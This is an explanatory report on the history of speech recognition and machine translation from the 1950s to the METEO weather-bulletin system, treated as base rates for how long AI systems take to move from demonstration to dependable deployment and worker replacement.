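# From Demonstration to Dependable Use: Speech Recognition and Machine Translation as Base Rates for AI Deployment Lag

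## What counts as a demonstration, a dependable deployment and a replaced worker

Speech recognition turns spoken words into text or commands, and machine translation turns text in one language into text in another. Both are among the oldest projects in computing, with working machines shown in the early 1950s. In 2026 both do a great deal of everyday work, but people still earn a living as translators, court reporters and transcriptionists. Their history is useful for forecasting how much time passes between an AI system's first public demonstration of a task and the point when people rely on it or lose work to it.

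The deployment lag for speech recognition depends on the endpoint chosen. One reasonable starting point is 1952, when a machine at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, recognized spoken digits. Employees of the State of Illinois began placing telephone calls by voice 26 years later, in 1978. It took well over forty years from the Bell Labs demonstration for ordinary buyers to be able to dictate whatever they liked to a machine. People are still paid to type up recordings, so the lag to full replacement has not ended. Each of these measurements is valid, but a forecaster who quotes one without its start and end points has said very little.

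### Four milestones

Most of the confusion goes away once four events have separate names.

| Milestone | Meaning | What to ask about a machine that recognizes digits |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A system does the task on inputs that its builders chose or restricted | Did it recognize digits from a speaker its builders picked? |
| Narrow deployment | Routine use on real inputs within one restricted kind of text or speech | Do people with business of their own speak numbers to it every day? |
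| General deployment | Routine use on whatever text or speech users supply | Can users say anything they like to it? |
| Replacement | Paid human work on the task falls because a machine does it | Do firms pay for less time from people who take down numbers? |

The Bell Labs machine is a clear case of a demonstration. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how it stored ten patterns, one per digit, each a rough record of the two lowest resonances in one person's voice. It matched each incoming sound to the closest pattern and was right 97% to 99% of the time for that speaker.

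Narrow deployment came later, and its date depends on how many users the definition requires. Stephen Moshier describes a machine that went into service in April 1978 and handled long-distance dialing and charge-account checks by voice for 4,000 Illinois state employees. A forecaster who requires use by the general public would look instead to a service like the one *Anser* (Nakatsu, 1990) describes, which used speech recognition to offer telephone banking to millions of customers in Japan.

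A system that recognizes only spoken digits can't be deployed for general speech, because it can't handle a caller who says anything else. Jurafsky and Martin count digit recognition among the tasks that engineers solved long ago, but in the same chapter, a draft of January 2026, they call automatic transcription of any speaker in any environment "still far from solved". The date of a demonstration or deployment is therefore meaningful only if the task is specified.

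Deploying a system does not necessarily replace workers. A voice dialer that saves callers from pressing buttons takes no work from anyone. If the same machine takes over checking charge accounts from a clerk, it may reduce that clerk's hours.

### Scoring a transcript

The usual score for a speech recognizer is the word error rate. A person first makes a careful transcript of the recording. The evaluator then lines up the machine's output with it, finds the smallest number of word changes that would turn one into the other, and divides by the length of the human transcript:

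word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose a manager dictates the ten words "Please send the signed contract to our Boston office today," and the machine types "Please send in the signed contract to our Austin office." It has inserted "in", substituted "Austin" for "Boston" and deleted "today". Three errors over ten words give an error rate of 30%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100% if the machine adds enough extra words.

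Each of the three errors in the example adds ten points to the error rate, even though the stray "in" is harmless and "Austin" sends a contract to the wrong city. Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers broadly agree that a score should weigh important words more heavily, but have not agreed on one that suits every application. Evaluators also tidy both texts before counting errors, for instance by dropping "um" or treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same, so two laboratories that tidy differently can publish different rates for identical output.

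Speech recognition error rates depend heavily on the recording. Jurafsky and Martin list rates that good systems reached around 2023 and 2024, including 1.4% on clean audiobook recordings, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, 11% on calls between family members, 25.5% on dinner parties with distant microphones, and 51.2% on a set of Swahili recordings. Newer systems may well do better on all of these. But a claim that speech recognition "reached 95% accuracy" in some year does not date a deployment, because it might describe a person reading aloud in a quiet room.

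### Scoring a translation

A recording has more or less one correct transcript. A sentence has many correct translations, which makes translation harder to score.

The cheap method is to measure overlap with translations that people have already made. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed the score that became standard. It starts from the share of the machine's single words that also occur in one of the human reference translations, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. A cap prevents cheating by repetition: if the machine prints "the" seven times and no reference contains it more than twice, the machine gets credit for 2 words out of 7. The four shares, p₁ to p₄, go into a geometric mean, and a penalty for short output multiplies the result:

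BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 when the machine's text is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the machine's text and r is the length of the reference. Without this factor, a machine could print only "of the" and match perfectly. Against a 16-word reference, the factor for those two words is e⁻⁷, less than a thousandth.

The BLEU score can distinguish good translations from bad ones, but it has no natural pass mark. In one example from Papineni and colleagues, a good English translation of a Chinese sentence matched the reference translations on 17 of 18 single words and 10 of 17 word pairs, while a clumsy one matched on 8 of 14 and 1 of 13. A human translator's work scored 0.35 out of 1 against four references but 0.26 against two, because there were fewer wordings to match. A correct phrase such as "East Asian economy" also loses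 points if every reference uses "economy of East Asia".

As machine translation improves, more of the difference between its output and the reference translation is a matter of taste. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) notes that overlap scores agree less with human judgment for this reason.

The expensive method is to have professional translators mark the errors. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) gave translators the whole document and asked them to highlight each error, name its type and grade its severity. A major error counted for 5 points, a minor one for 1, a small punctuation slip for 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyze for 25, so lower totals are better. *MQM-APE* (2024) gives the example "Please ask, what is the order situation now?" The annotators marked "Please ask" as a major mistranslation and "situation"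 as a minor awkwardness, which comes to 6 points on this scale.

Whether a machine appears to translate as well as a human can depend on who judges it. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators rescore entries from a 2020 translation contest. For Chinese to English, the contest's crowd workers, who were mostly not translators, had ranked a human translation last of nine entries. The professionals ranked it ahead of all eight machines, with 3.62 error points per segment against 5.03 for the best machine.

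Professional annotators often disagree about where the errors in a translation are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that in the 2025 edition of the same contest, human annotators scored only 47% on a measure of how well their marked passages overlapped, while the best automatic raters scored 9% to 13%. A small gap between a machine and a person on such a test is therefore weak evidence for dating any milestone.

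### What an error costs

None of these scores has a threshold above which a system becomes dependable, because dependability depends on what the system is used for. A rough rule is that people can safely act on a machine's output without checking it when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do them, is less than the burden of checking.

Someone reading a foreign newspaper on the web can put up with many mistakes, because the rest of the article usually makes the meaning clear and the alternative is probably not to read it at all. Mistakes matter more on a drug label, because it is short, the patient acts on it directly, and a patient who cannot read the English has no way to notice them. Sharif and Tse (2010), in *Accuracy of computer-generated, Spanish-language medicine labels*, found at least one error in half of the Spanish labels they examined, a rate that a web reader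 might have tolerated. In one, "once a day" had become eleven times a day, because "once" is the Spanish word for eleven.

The same product can also be dependable in one language and dangerous in another. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) had professional translators grade a machine and a human translation of 148 passages from a Seattle children's hospital's discharge instructions, without knowing which was which. They counted errors serious enough to delay or impair care or harm the patient.

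| Language | Passages with a serious error, machine | Passages with a serious error, professional translator |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The machine was a dedicated Microsoft translation program, which hospital staff had preferred to a large language model, so the figures don't show how well the best systems of 2026 perform. The right-hand column shows that the professionals made serious errors too, and a fair test of dependability compares the machine with the help people would otherwise get.

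Average scores also hide rare but serious failures. Zouhar and colleagues gave leading systems the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" to translate into Czech, and every one used a feminine word for the nurses. They suggest that a single critical failure may lose a user's trust, which would explain why the public regards machine translation as unreliable despite its high test scores.

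Operators can get around this by having the system pass inputs it cannot handle to a person, which is called rejection. The automation rate is the share of items that the system finishes without human help. If a telephone service takes 100 calls and passes 20 to a person, its automation rate is 80%, and it may be very accurate on those 80. Many systems can raise accuracy by lowering the automation rate, or the reverse, so a report of high accuracy should also give the automation rate.

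### Jobs, hours and prices

Of the four milestones, replacement is the hardest to assign a date to, because paid work can shrink in several ways that do not happen together. A hypothetical agency has ten translators who each produce 2,000 words a day. It switches to post-editing, in which translators correct a machine's first draft, and each translator's daily output doubles to 4,000 words. The agency cuts its price per word by 40%, and customers respond by sending twice as much text.

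The price has fallen at once and the human time per page has halved, but the same ten people still work the same number of hours, so no replacement has occurred on the definition above. If the amount of text customers send later stops growing and the software keeps improving, hours will fall next, and headcount last. The delay between falling hours and falling headcount is longer for freelancers, since one who loses a third of her assignments still counts as one translator in a survey of jobs. Purchases can change at a different time again, as when a shop pastes its menu into a free website and stops buying a translation, though no translator was dismissed.

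Prices and jobs can also fall because of a recession or because buyers find cheaper workers abroad, so a decline that starts after a machine appears is not by itself evidence that the machine replaced workers.

The share of people who use a technology is a poor stand-in for any of these measures. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread much as earlier technologies did, cites an early estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI and another that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Both figures could describe the same month, and a forecaster who took the first as a sign of lost work would have dated replacement much too early.

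### Lags and base rates

A deployment lag is the number of years from a stated start point (a demonstration or laboratory result) to a stated end point (deployment or replacement). The lag from the demonstration of the 1952 digit machine to the narrow deployment of the Illinois dialing service is 26 years.

People often use lags like this without naming them. A homeowner wants to know how long a new kitchen will take, and the builder says eight weeks. She could study the builder's plan or ask her neighbors. Ten households on her street have started new kitchens. Seven finished, after 8, 9, 10, 12, 12, 14 and 20 weeks. The other three are still unfinished after 15, 18 and 25 weeks.

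The ten kitchens are her reference class, the set of past cases with which she compares the new one. A base rate is how often, or how fast, an outcome occurred in the reference class. Five of the ten kitchens were finished within 12 weeks, so the base rate for finishing that fast is 50%. The three unfinished kitchens are censored cases, which means that the end point has not come and she knows only a minimum time for each. If she leaves them out because they have no final number, the base rate becomes five out of seven, or 71%, and she will plan for a much quicker job than the street's experience supports. Statisticians have formulas that use unfinished cases without guessing how they end.

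Her choice of street also matters. If she had asked only people who hired the same builder, or everyone in the city who had redone any room, she would have had a different reference class and probably a different answer. She can't calculate which class is right, so she has to argue that the past cases resemble hers in the ways that affect how long the work takes.

The drug label is one of many censored cases in speech recognition and machine translation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, as it stood in July 2026, American health programs that use machine translation must have a qualified human translator review the result whenever accuracy is essential. For such translations in those programs, the lag from the first demonstrations of machine translation to deployment without a human check is more than seventy years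 so far. Part of that lag is due to the quality of the software and part to the law, but how much is due to each cannot be determined from its length alone.

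## First demonstrations and the forecasts made from them, 1952 to 1976

The seventy-year lag in machine translation began on 7 January 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The New York Times put the story on its front page, and people still cite the forecasts made that week as a standard example of overconfidence about AI. Speech recognition was first demonstrated in 1952. A prominent engineer later predicted that it would fail, while a group of scientists advising the US government promised that it would succeed. Most of these forecasts were based on small demonstrations, so the exact contents of those demonstrations matter.

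### Six rules and 250 words

Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg war crimes trials. He went to the first machine translation conference in 1952 as a skeptic, came back an enthusiast and decided the field needed a practical experiment (Hutchins 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). IBM supplied a programmer, Peter Sheridan, and its 701 computer, which rented for $15,000 a month. Paul Garvin, a linguist at Georgetown, did the language work.

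The dictionary held 250 items, some whole words and others stems or endings. The team picked the 60 or so sentences in advance. Most were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, as in "They prepare TNT out of coal" and "Gasoline is obtained out of crude oil". About 20 covered other subjects. An operator who knew no Russian typed each sentence in Roman letters onto punched cards.

Each dictionary entry carried one or two English equivalents and up to three numerical codes. The first code selected one of six rules, and the others were labels used when applying the rules to neighboring words. Rule 1 swapped two words, so that *gyeneral mayor* came out as "major general". Rules 2, 4 and 5 chose between two English equivalents by checking a neighboring word for a label. Rule 3 turned a case ending, the suffix that marks a Russian noun's role in the sentence, into an English preposition before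 the noun, unless a label on the preceding word made the preposition unnecessary. Rule 6 used the first equivalent and kept the word order.

The table follows one sentence through the program, *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*, using the codes that Hutchins reproduces.

| Entry | English choices | What the program did | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Rule 6: copied it | magnitude |
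| ugl- | coal, angle | Rule 2: found label 222 on the next entry, so took the second choice | angle |
| -a | of, (nothing) | Rule 3: found no label 23 just before, so took "of" and moved it forward | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Rule 6: copied it | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation, the relation | Rule 5: found label 25 on the next word's ending, so took the second choice | the relation |
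| -yem | by, (nothing) | Rule 3: found no label 23, so took "by" and moved it forward | by the relation |
| dlyin- and -i | length; of, (nothing) | Rules 6 and 3, as above | of length |
| dug- and -i | arc; of, (nothing) | Rules 6 and 3, as above | of arc |
| k | to, for | Rule 2: found label 221 on the next entry, so took the first choice | to |
| radyius- | radius | Rule 6: copied it | radius |
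| -u | to, (nothing) | Rule 3: found label 23 on *k*, so printed nothing | |

The translation was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." Without the label on *k*, the translation would have ended with "to to radius".

The New York Times reported that the instructions chose the meaning that best fitted the context. The choice between "angle" and "coal" is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Hutchins points out that these are separate Russian words with different endings, *ugla* ("of angle") and *uglya* ("of coal"). The ambiguity arose only because Garvin had cut both to the same stem.

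Garvin later acknowledged how little the rules could do. They searched only adjacent items, chose between two equivalents at most, and gave each case ending either one fixed preposition or none. The sample had no questions, negatives or compound sentences. The dictionary stored verbs whole, in a few fixed forms, which avoided the problem of Russian verb endings.

The program worked as its makers described, although rival researchers suspected that the computer had only printed stored English sentences. With a larger dictionary, it would have produced more chemistry sentences on the same patterns. The other 20 sentences generalized least, because they depended on entries that the team had written specifically for them, yet they seemed to show the most breadth. Reporters mostly quoted these, presumably because they were more interesting than the chemistry sentences, and the Christian Science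 Monitor's reporter called them "a real workout" for the machine.

### What Dostert predicted

Dostert told the Monitor that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machine translation "in important functional areas of several languages" might "well be an accomplished fact", according to the press reports reprinted in *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994). This forecast was narrower than the one in the popular version of the story, in which the researchers promised to solve machine translation within three to five years. Dostert added that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, and he compared the event to Kitty Hawk, where the Wright brothers first flew.

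The same span appears in two more forecasts. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM told the Times that the company would design a special translating computer, which should be ready in three to five years, when the Georgetown scholars expected to finish the linguistic work. Hurd's statement comes closest to the popular version of the forecast. Dostert thought that machines able to read printed Russian were "possibly three to five years" away, according to a New York Herald Tribune report that Hutchins quotes in his slides on the experiment.

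Other newspaper forecasts were looser. The Monitor's reporter wrote that IBM and Georgetown expected "a number of 'brains'" to be translating all languages within a few years. The Herald Tribune reported that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Hutchins doubts that all of this came from Dostert. A Monitor editorial two days after its news report more soberly noted that 250 words were a long way from the several hundred thousand in a language.

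Dostert's forecast failed even with the qualifications that the popular version drops. The period it covered ended in January 1959. Georgetown got no official money for further research until June 1956, when the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid for a grant through the National Science Foundation, apparently because Soviet researchers had built a similar system. The enlarged Georgetown team studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them. The US Air Force did not have a Russian translation system in full operation until February 1964, ten years after the demonstration, and that system handled only one language and relied on human editors.

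### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who had worked on machine translation in its first years, thought the field was pursuing the wrong goal. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he based his argument on one sentence, "The box was in the pen."

In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy named John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers of English pick the enclosure at once. The grammar and neighboring words don't settle the choice, but readers know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are, and that a toy box fits only in a playpen. No program or dictionary had this knowledge, so Bar-Hillel concluded that "no existing or imaginable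 program" could choose correctly, except by some special rule that would fail on the next example.

Bar-Hillel was arguing against Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped start machine translation research. Weaver had proposed that a program could settle the meaning of any word by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the page, and that Weaver had wrongly applied it to computers.

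Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually responded that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and the number of facts people know is infinite. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious plan for making a computer do the same.

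Bar-Hillel was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain no such sentences. But if they turn up occasionally and nobody can predict where, a service that promises the quality of a qualified translator needs a person to check everything. He also warned against taking early progress as a sign that the problem was nearly solved. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible renderings. A program that leaves only four words undecided, with three choices each, cuts the possibilities to 3⁴, or about 80, and seems almost finished. He expected the remaining fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the first four-fifths, and the last few percent to stay out of reach.

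Bar-Hillel was right that good translation takes knowledge of the world, but he assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down, and he wrongly concluded that no program could have it. Large language models learn it from huge amounts of text and now handle the pen sentence easily. They still make mistakes on harder sentences of the same kind, such as the one about the two nurses and the men's world record, which requires applying a fact about sport.

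Bar-Hillel (1962) later made the forecast stronger, writing that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific text, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". The forecast held for decades but has since failed. In the Seattle hospital test, the machine's Spanish translations matched the professional's on serious errors.

His practical advice has held up better. In 1960 no translation center divided the work between computers and people, and he blamed this on the pursuit of full automation. If he was right, some of the early delay came from researchers and their sponsors waiting for a complete solution when a partial one was available.

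### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which were paying for the research. The main evidence in ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) came from the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, which used a computer to translate about 100,000 words of Russian science into English every working day. This counts as a narrow deployment, ten years after the 1954 demonstration, because the Air Force used the system routinely on one kind of text. It was also labor-intensive, requiring 44 people, 28 of them editors who corrected the output.

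The committee compared this operation with alternatives including the Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent work to specialists who translated part-time at home. The office charged by the English word, so the table converts its price to a rate per Russian word, using the committee's ratio of 1.35 English words to each Russian word.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Time taken |
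|---|---|---|
| Air Force computer plus human editing | $36 | 109 days on average, 44 for urgent work |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | No figure |
| Air Force outside contractors | $33 | 65 days plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 | 50 pages in 15 days |

The $36 leaves out overhead and the cost of the equipment, while the contractors' $33 includes their overhead. A contractor would have taken about 75 days to translate a typical 8,000-word document, a month less than the Air Force's computer operation. The computer itself processed more than 7,500 words an hour, but documents waited in a queue at each of many steps. Editing and laying out the final pages made up over 70% of the cost.

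Quality was also poor. In one test, people reading raw machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower than with human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension. When a human had edited the machine's text, they were 11% slower and scored 13% lower. In another test, John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist on the committee, had 18 undergraduates who knew no Russian rate translated sentences for clarity on a nine-point scale, without telling them which came from a machine. Three human translations averaged 8.3, 8.2 and 7.4, and three machine translations averaged 5.7, 5.5 and 4.7. A score of 5 meant that readers could get the general idea only after considerable study.

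Bad output can still be worth having if it is cheap enough, and the committee worked out when that would be the case for unedited text:

saving per 1,000 words = H − M − W × N × (Tm − Th)

A human translation cost $21.60 per 1,000 words and a raw machine translation cost $7.63. The committee estimated that 1,000 words took 0.16 hours to read in machine translation and 0.08 hours in human translation. At $10 an hour, the slower reading cost 80 cents per reader, so the machine's $13.97 advantage disappeared at the eighteenth reader. One agency made 175 copies of about 90% of its translations. If 175 people had read each one, raw machine translation would have cost about $126 more per 1,000 words than human translation.

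That calculation depends heavily on its inputs. The committee assumed that raw output took twice as long to read, a figure from Carroll's experiment. With the 21% slowdown from the physics test instead, the break-even point moves to between 65 and 85 readers. The number of copies is also not the same as the number of readers, and the committee itself worried about translations that nobody read. By the committee's own figures, raw machine translation saves $13 out of $21.60 on a document with one reader. Free web translation later served similar readers, who wanted a page for themselves.

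ALPAC also found that the United States had plenty of translators. About 500 were registered as looking for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no openings for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Federal translators earned about $6,850 a year, compared with $9,000 for the median government scientist. The whole industry employed fewer than 5,000 people, including part-timers, and the government spent about $13 million a year on translation. The committee was puzzled that agencies wanted to mechanize such a small, cheap industry. By its count, they had already spent $20 million over ten years on research to do so.

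The 1966 ALPAC report concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended funding the scientific study of language by computer and tools to help human translators. Such tools had already helped at a West German military agency, where translators who used ordinary reference books took 66% longer on average than those given a computer-generated list of the technical terms in their text. The list also cut errors by a third.

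Large-scale American funding ended for about twenty years. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found only a few institutions still running projects. But the ALPAC report's role in this decline is overstated. Hutchins (1996) notes in *ALPAC* that the universities of Washington and Michigan had stopped their projects in 1962 and Harvard in 1964, and that Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Two other university projects continued into the 1970s.

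Hutchins agrees with the committee about the quality of the output and the value of tools for translators. His main objection is that the committee considered only the needs of American scientists and government agencies, mostly for Russian, and ignored businesses and every other pair of languages. A surplus of Russian translators in Washington is weak evidence about demand in a country with two official languages or at a company that exports to twenty countries. Canada's METEO program, which translated weather bulletins, was in daily use within about eleven years of the report.

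Hutchins also thinks the ALPAC report presented some evidence unfairly. Of 22 translators who tried editing machine output, eight found it harder than translating, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, yet the main text quotes at length one man who found it a waste of time. The report's $20 million estimate of spending included equipment and loosely related research, and Hutchins puts the true figure for American machine translation research nearer $12 million or $13 million. The committee also invited readers to compare recent output with the more readable sentences of 1954, as though the field had gone backward. The 1954 team had built its system around those sentences, while the four later systems were translating an article that nobody had prepared for them, and two of them were still experimental.

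### Spoken digits and Pierce's letter

Bell Labs' digit recognizer of 1952, nicknamed Audrey, worked on speech of telephone quality at normal speed. The circuit split the sound into bands below and above 900 cycles per second and estimated the main frequency in each. Biddulph, Balashek and Davis (1952) explained in *Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* that an engineer could make the machine about as accurate for a new speaker by analyzing that person's speech and then adjusting the circuit, but that it could not handle a series of speakers without such adjustments. Time called Audrey "an electronic telephone girl", which suggests that its reporter had in mind the job of a telephone operator, who hears a new voice on almost every call.

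IBM's Shoebox, shown at the Seattle World's Fair in 1962, recognized 16 words, the ten digits and six commands such as "plus" and "total", which a person could speak to make an attached adding machine do sums. *Machine recognition of human language*, a survey from the 1960s, described the previous decade's machines as limited to very small vocabularies and to speakers for whom their builders had adjusted them. No machine could yet deal with continuous speech, in which words run together, and the survey correctly predicted that none would before the end of the decade.

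In 1969 Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, wrote a letter about speech recognition to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* (Wilpon, 1994) summarizes his argument that a machine would have to understand speech to transcribe it as people do, which would take great advances in linguistics and a knowledge of everyday human experience. Pierce thought this hopeless, and he wrote of the "mad inventors and unreliable engineers" at work in the field. He compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for getting gold out of the sea, curing cancer or going to the moon, which people reached that same year.

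Pierce's argument is close to Bar-Hillel's about translation and has a similar record. Wilpon, who worked on speech recognition at AT&T, judged 25 years after Pierce's letter that Pierce had been completely correct about the hard task, since no machine could transcribe natural speech as well as a trained stenographer. But Pierce had missed that a recognizer with a tiny vocabulary could be worth money. By 1994, automating some telephone operators' work was worth more than $100 million a year. Wilpon thought the letter had curtailed research but not stopped it.

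### A five-year target, met on time

In 1971 a group of scientists proposed a five-year research program to the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and specified what a system would have to do by 1976. It had to accept connected speech from several cooperative speakers, in a quiet room and through a good microphone, with only slight tuning to each speaker. It had to handle a 1,000-word vocabulary, used within an artificial grammar and a restricted task, and get the meaning wrong in fewer than 10% of sentences. It had to process speech in at most a few times its duration on a computer that executed 100 million instructions a second, which was very fast for the time. Five institutions took part in the program, according to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*.

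Carnegie-Mellon University's Harpy passed in 1976. Raj Reddy, who led the work, gives the results in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and took requests to search a collection of documents. It had a word error rate of 3% and misunderstood 5% of sentences. Carnegie-Mellon's first attempt, in 1972, had averaged a 45% word error rate over a range of tasks.

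Much of the gain came from fixing in advance what a speaker could say. Harpy's builders compiled every sentence the grammar allowed, with its possible pronunciations, into a single network. To recognize a sentence, Harpy searched for the path that best matched the sound. At each step it kept only the best path so far and its close rivals, which saved a great deal of computing. At a typical point in a sentence only about 33 words could come next, so the program rarely had to choose among all 1,011 words.

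Reddy called this one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. But the scientists had predicted a demonstration under stated conditions, and Harpy was far from being a product. It needed about 28 million instructions for each second of speech, a tenth of what the target allowed, but the laboratory's PDP-10 still took roughly a minute to run them. A multiprocessor version ran faster than people spoke, though only on some tasks. Each sentence cost about $5 to process, while someone who wanted a document could type the request at almost no cost. Each new user also had to read out 20 to 30 sentences before using the system. The method used a lot of memory and did not extend easily to vocabularies above 10,000 words.

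No service followed, and ARPA did not fund speech recognition on this scale again until the mid-1980s.

### What the builders controlled

Each demonstrated system was accurate within limits its builders had set, but ordinary users would have gone outside most of those limits on the first day.

| Demonstration | What the builders controlled | What ordinary use would have varied |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs digits, 1952 | One adjusted-for voice, ten words | Callers' voices, and anything they said besides digits |
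| Georgetown-IBM, 1954 | The sentences, and a dictionary written to fit them | Vocabulary, sentence structure, and words with several meanings |
| IBM Shoebox, 1962 | Sixteen words, to control an adding machine | The words people chose and the jobs they wanted done |
| Harpy, 1976 | Five trained speakers, a close microphone, a fixed grammar | Strangers, telephone lines, and sentences outside the grammar |

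For two of the four, there is evidence of how much the limits mattered. ALPAC's comparison of the 1954 sentences with mid-1960s output was a bad measure of progress, but it shows clearly what happens when someone other than the developers chooses the text. Given a Russian article on space biology, the Air Force system produced "cages of different fabrics in culture" where the author meant cells of different tissues. A system developed directly from the Georgetown project translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets".

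Reddy's group tested the speech recognizer Harpy on strings of digits. With templates made for each speaker, it got 2% of the digits wrong. With one set of templates for 20 people, ten of them new to the system, the error rate was 7%, and over a telephone it rose to 11%. If errors are independent, the chance of getting a seven-digit telephone number entirely right is 87% at the 2% error rate (0.98⁷), 60% at 7% and 44% at 11%, so an Audrey-style operator built on Harpy would have misheard more than half of its callers' numbers over the telephone.

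Grammar made a similar difference. Using the same 1,011-word vocabulary, Hearsay-II, another Carnegie-Mellon system in the same program, got 16% of sentences wrong with a simple grammar and 42% with a more complex one.

A forecaster in 1954 or 1976 could have asked for numbers like these before predicting anything about general use. The builders of the first dependable services in the later 1970s avoided much of the problem by choosing tasks with real inputs that already varied little, such as weather bulletins and spoken telephone numbers.

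## The first dependable services, 1975 to 1994

Canadian law requires the federal government to serve the public in English and French, including in its weather forecasts. In the mid-1970s a translator in Montreal watched a teletype for English bulletins, typed a French version of each one and passed it to an operator for transmission, all within about 30 minutes. Kittredge, in *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada*, describes how the same phrases came up so often that translators got bored and made many mistakes. Few stayed longer than six months. In *The METEO System* (1982), Thouin, whose company later finished and maintained the software, credits one of these translators with the idea that a computer might do the job.

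A machine translation group at the University of Montreal, known as TAUM, needed a task of this kind. By 1973 it had an experimental English-French program that could deal with most English sentence structures, but the grammar had grown too big for any computer's working memory and was still incomplete. On 15 May 1975 the government's Translation Bureau hired the group to write a program for weather forecasts only. The first version was ready a year later, and a working one a year after that. METEO went into service on 25 May 1977 with bulletins from Halifax and Toronto, and it covered the whole country from June 1978. (Chandioux and Grimaila (1996), in *"Specialized" Machine Translation*, give March 1977 as the start.)

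The contract led to a national service in three years, but METEO's first day of use came 23 years after the Georgetown-IBM demonstration. The US Air Force's Russian system had started earlier, but it depended on human editors. Kittredge calls METEO the first system to translate large amounts of ordinary text into output that normally needed no revision.

### How METEO translated a bulletin

Eight regional offices typed their forecasts into a national telecommunications network that carried them to the Canadian Meteorological Center outside Montreal. The center's main computer mostly simulated the atmosphere, but paused every few minutes to run METEO on any new forecasts. This took about 15 minutes of computing a day. The program worked in six steps.

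1. It checked the code at the head of each message and kept only the kinds of forecast it could handle. Ice warnings and general summaries of the weather went to translators.
2. It split the bulletin into a heading, a title, a list of places and the forecast itself.
3. It expanded abbreviations, looked up every word in a dictionary, and converted times to the 24-hour clock.
4. It tried to fit each sentence into one of a few patterns.
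5. If the sentence fitted, it put the French words in order and made the adjectives agree with their nouns.
6. If the sentence did not fit, the English appeared on a translator's screen. Once the translator had typed in the French, the program put the bulletin together and sent it back over the network.

The fourth step was possible because forecasters write in a telegraphic style. Nearly every sentence belonged to one of five types, such as statements of wind speed or temperature. The most important type described the state of the sky and had four parts, usually in the same order: a condition, a change or qualification, a place and a time. Only the condition was compulsory. In "Sunny with cloudy periods today", the condition is "sunny", the qualification is "with cloudy periods" and the time is "today". Every sentence of this type had to contain a word that the dictionary marked as a weather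 condition, such as "rain" or "cloudiness", and the program built the rest of its analysis around that word.

METEO rejected any sentence it could not analyze completely, even if the only problem was one unknown word or a construction with two possible readings. The designers chose not to offer partial translations or lists of alternatives, so the translator received only the English sentence. Most rejections came from forecasters' slips in punctuation, spacing or layout, and many of the others from words missing from the dictionary. Unusual grammar was the rarest cause, and it appeared mainly in emergencies, when a forecaster abandoned the shorthand and wrote a full sentence beginning "Persons in or near this area should be on the lookout". Such grammar made up less than 1% of a typical text, and Kittredge thought that covering it would have greatly enlarged the program for little benefit.

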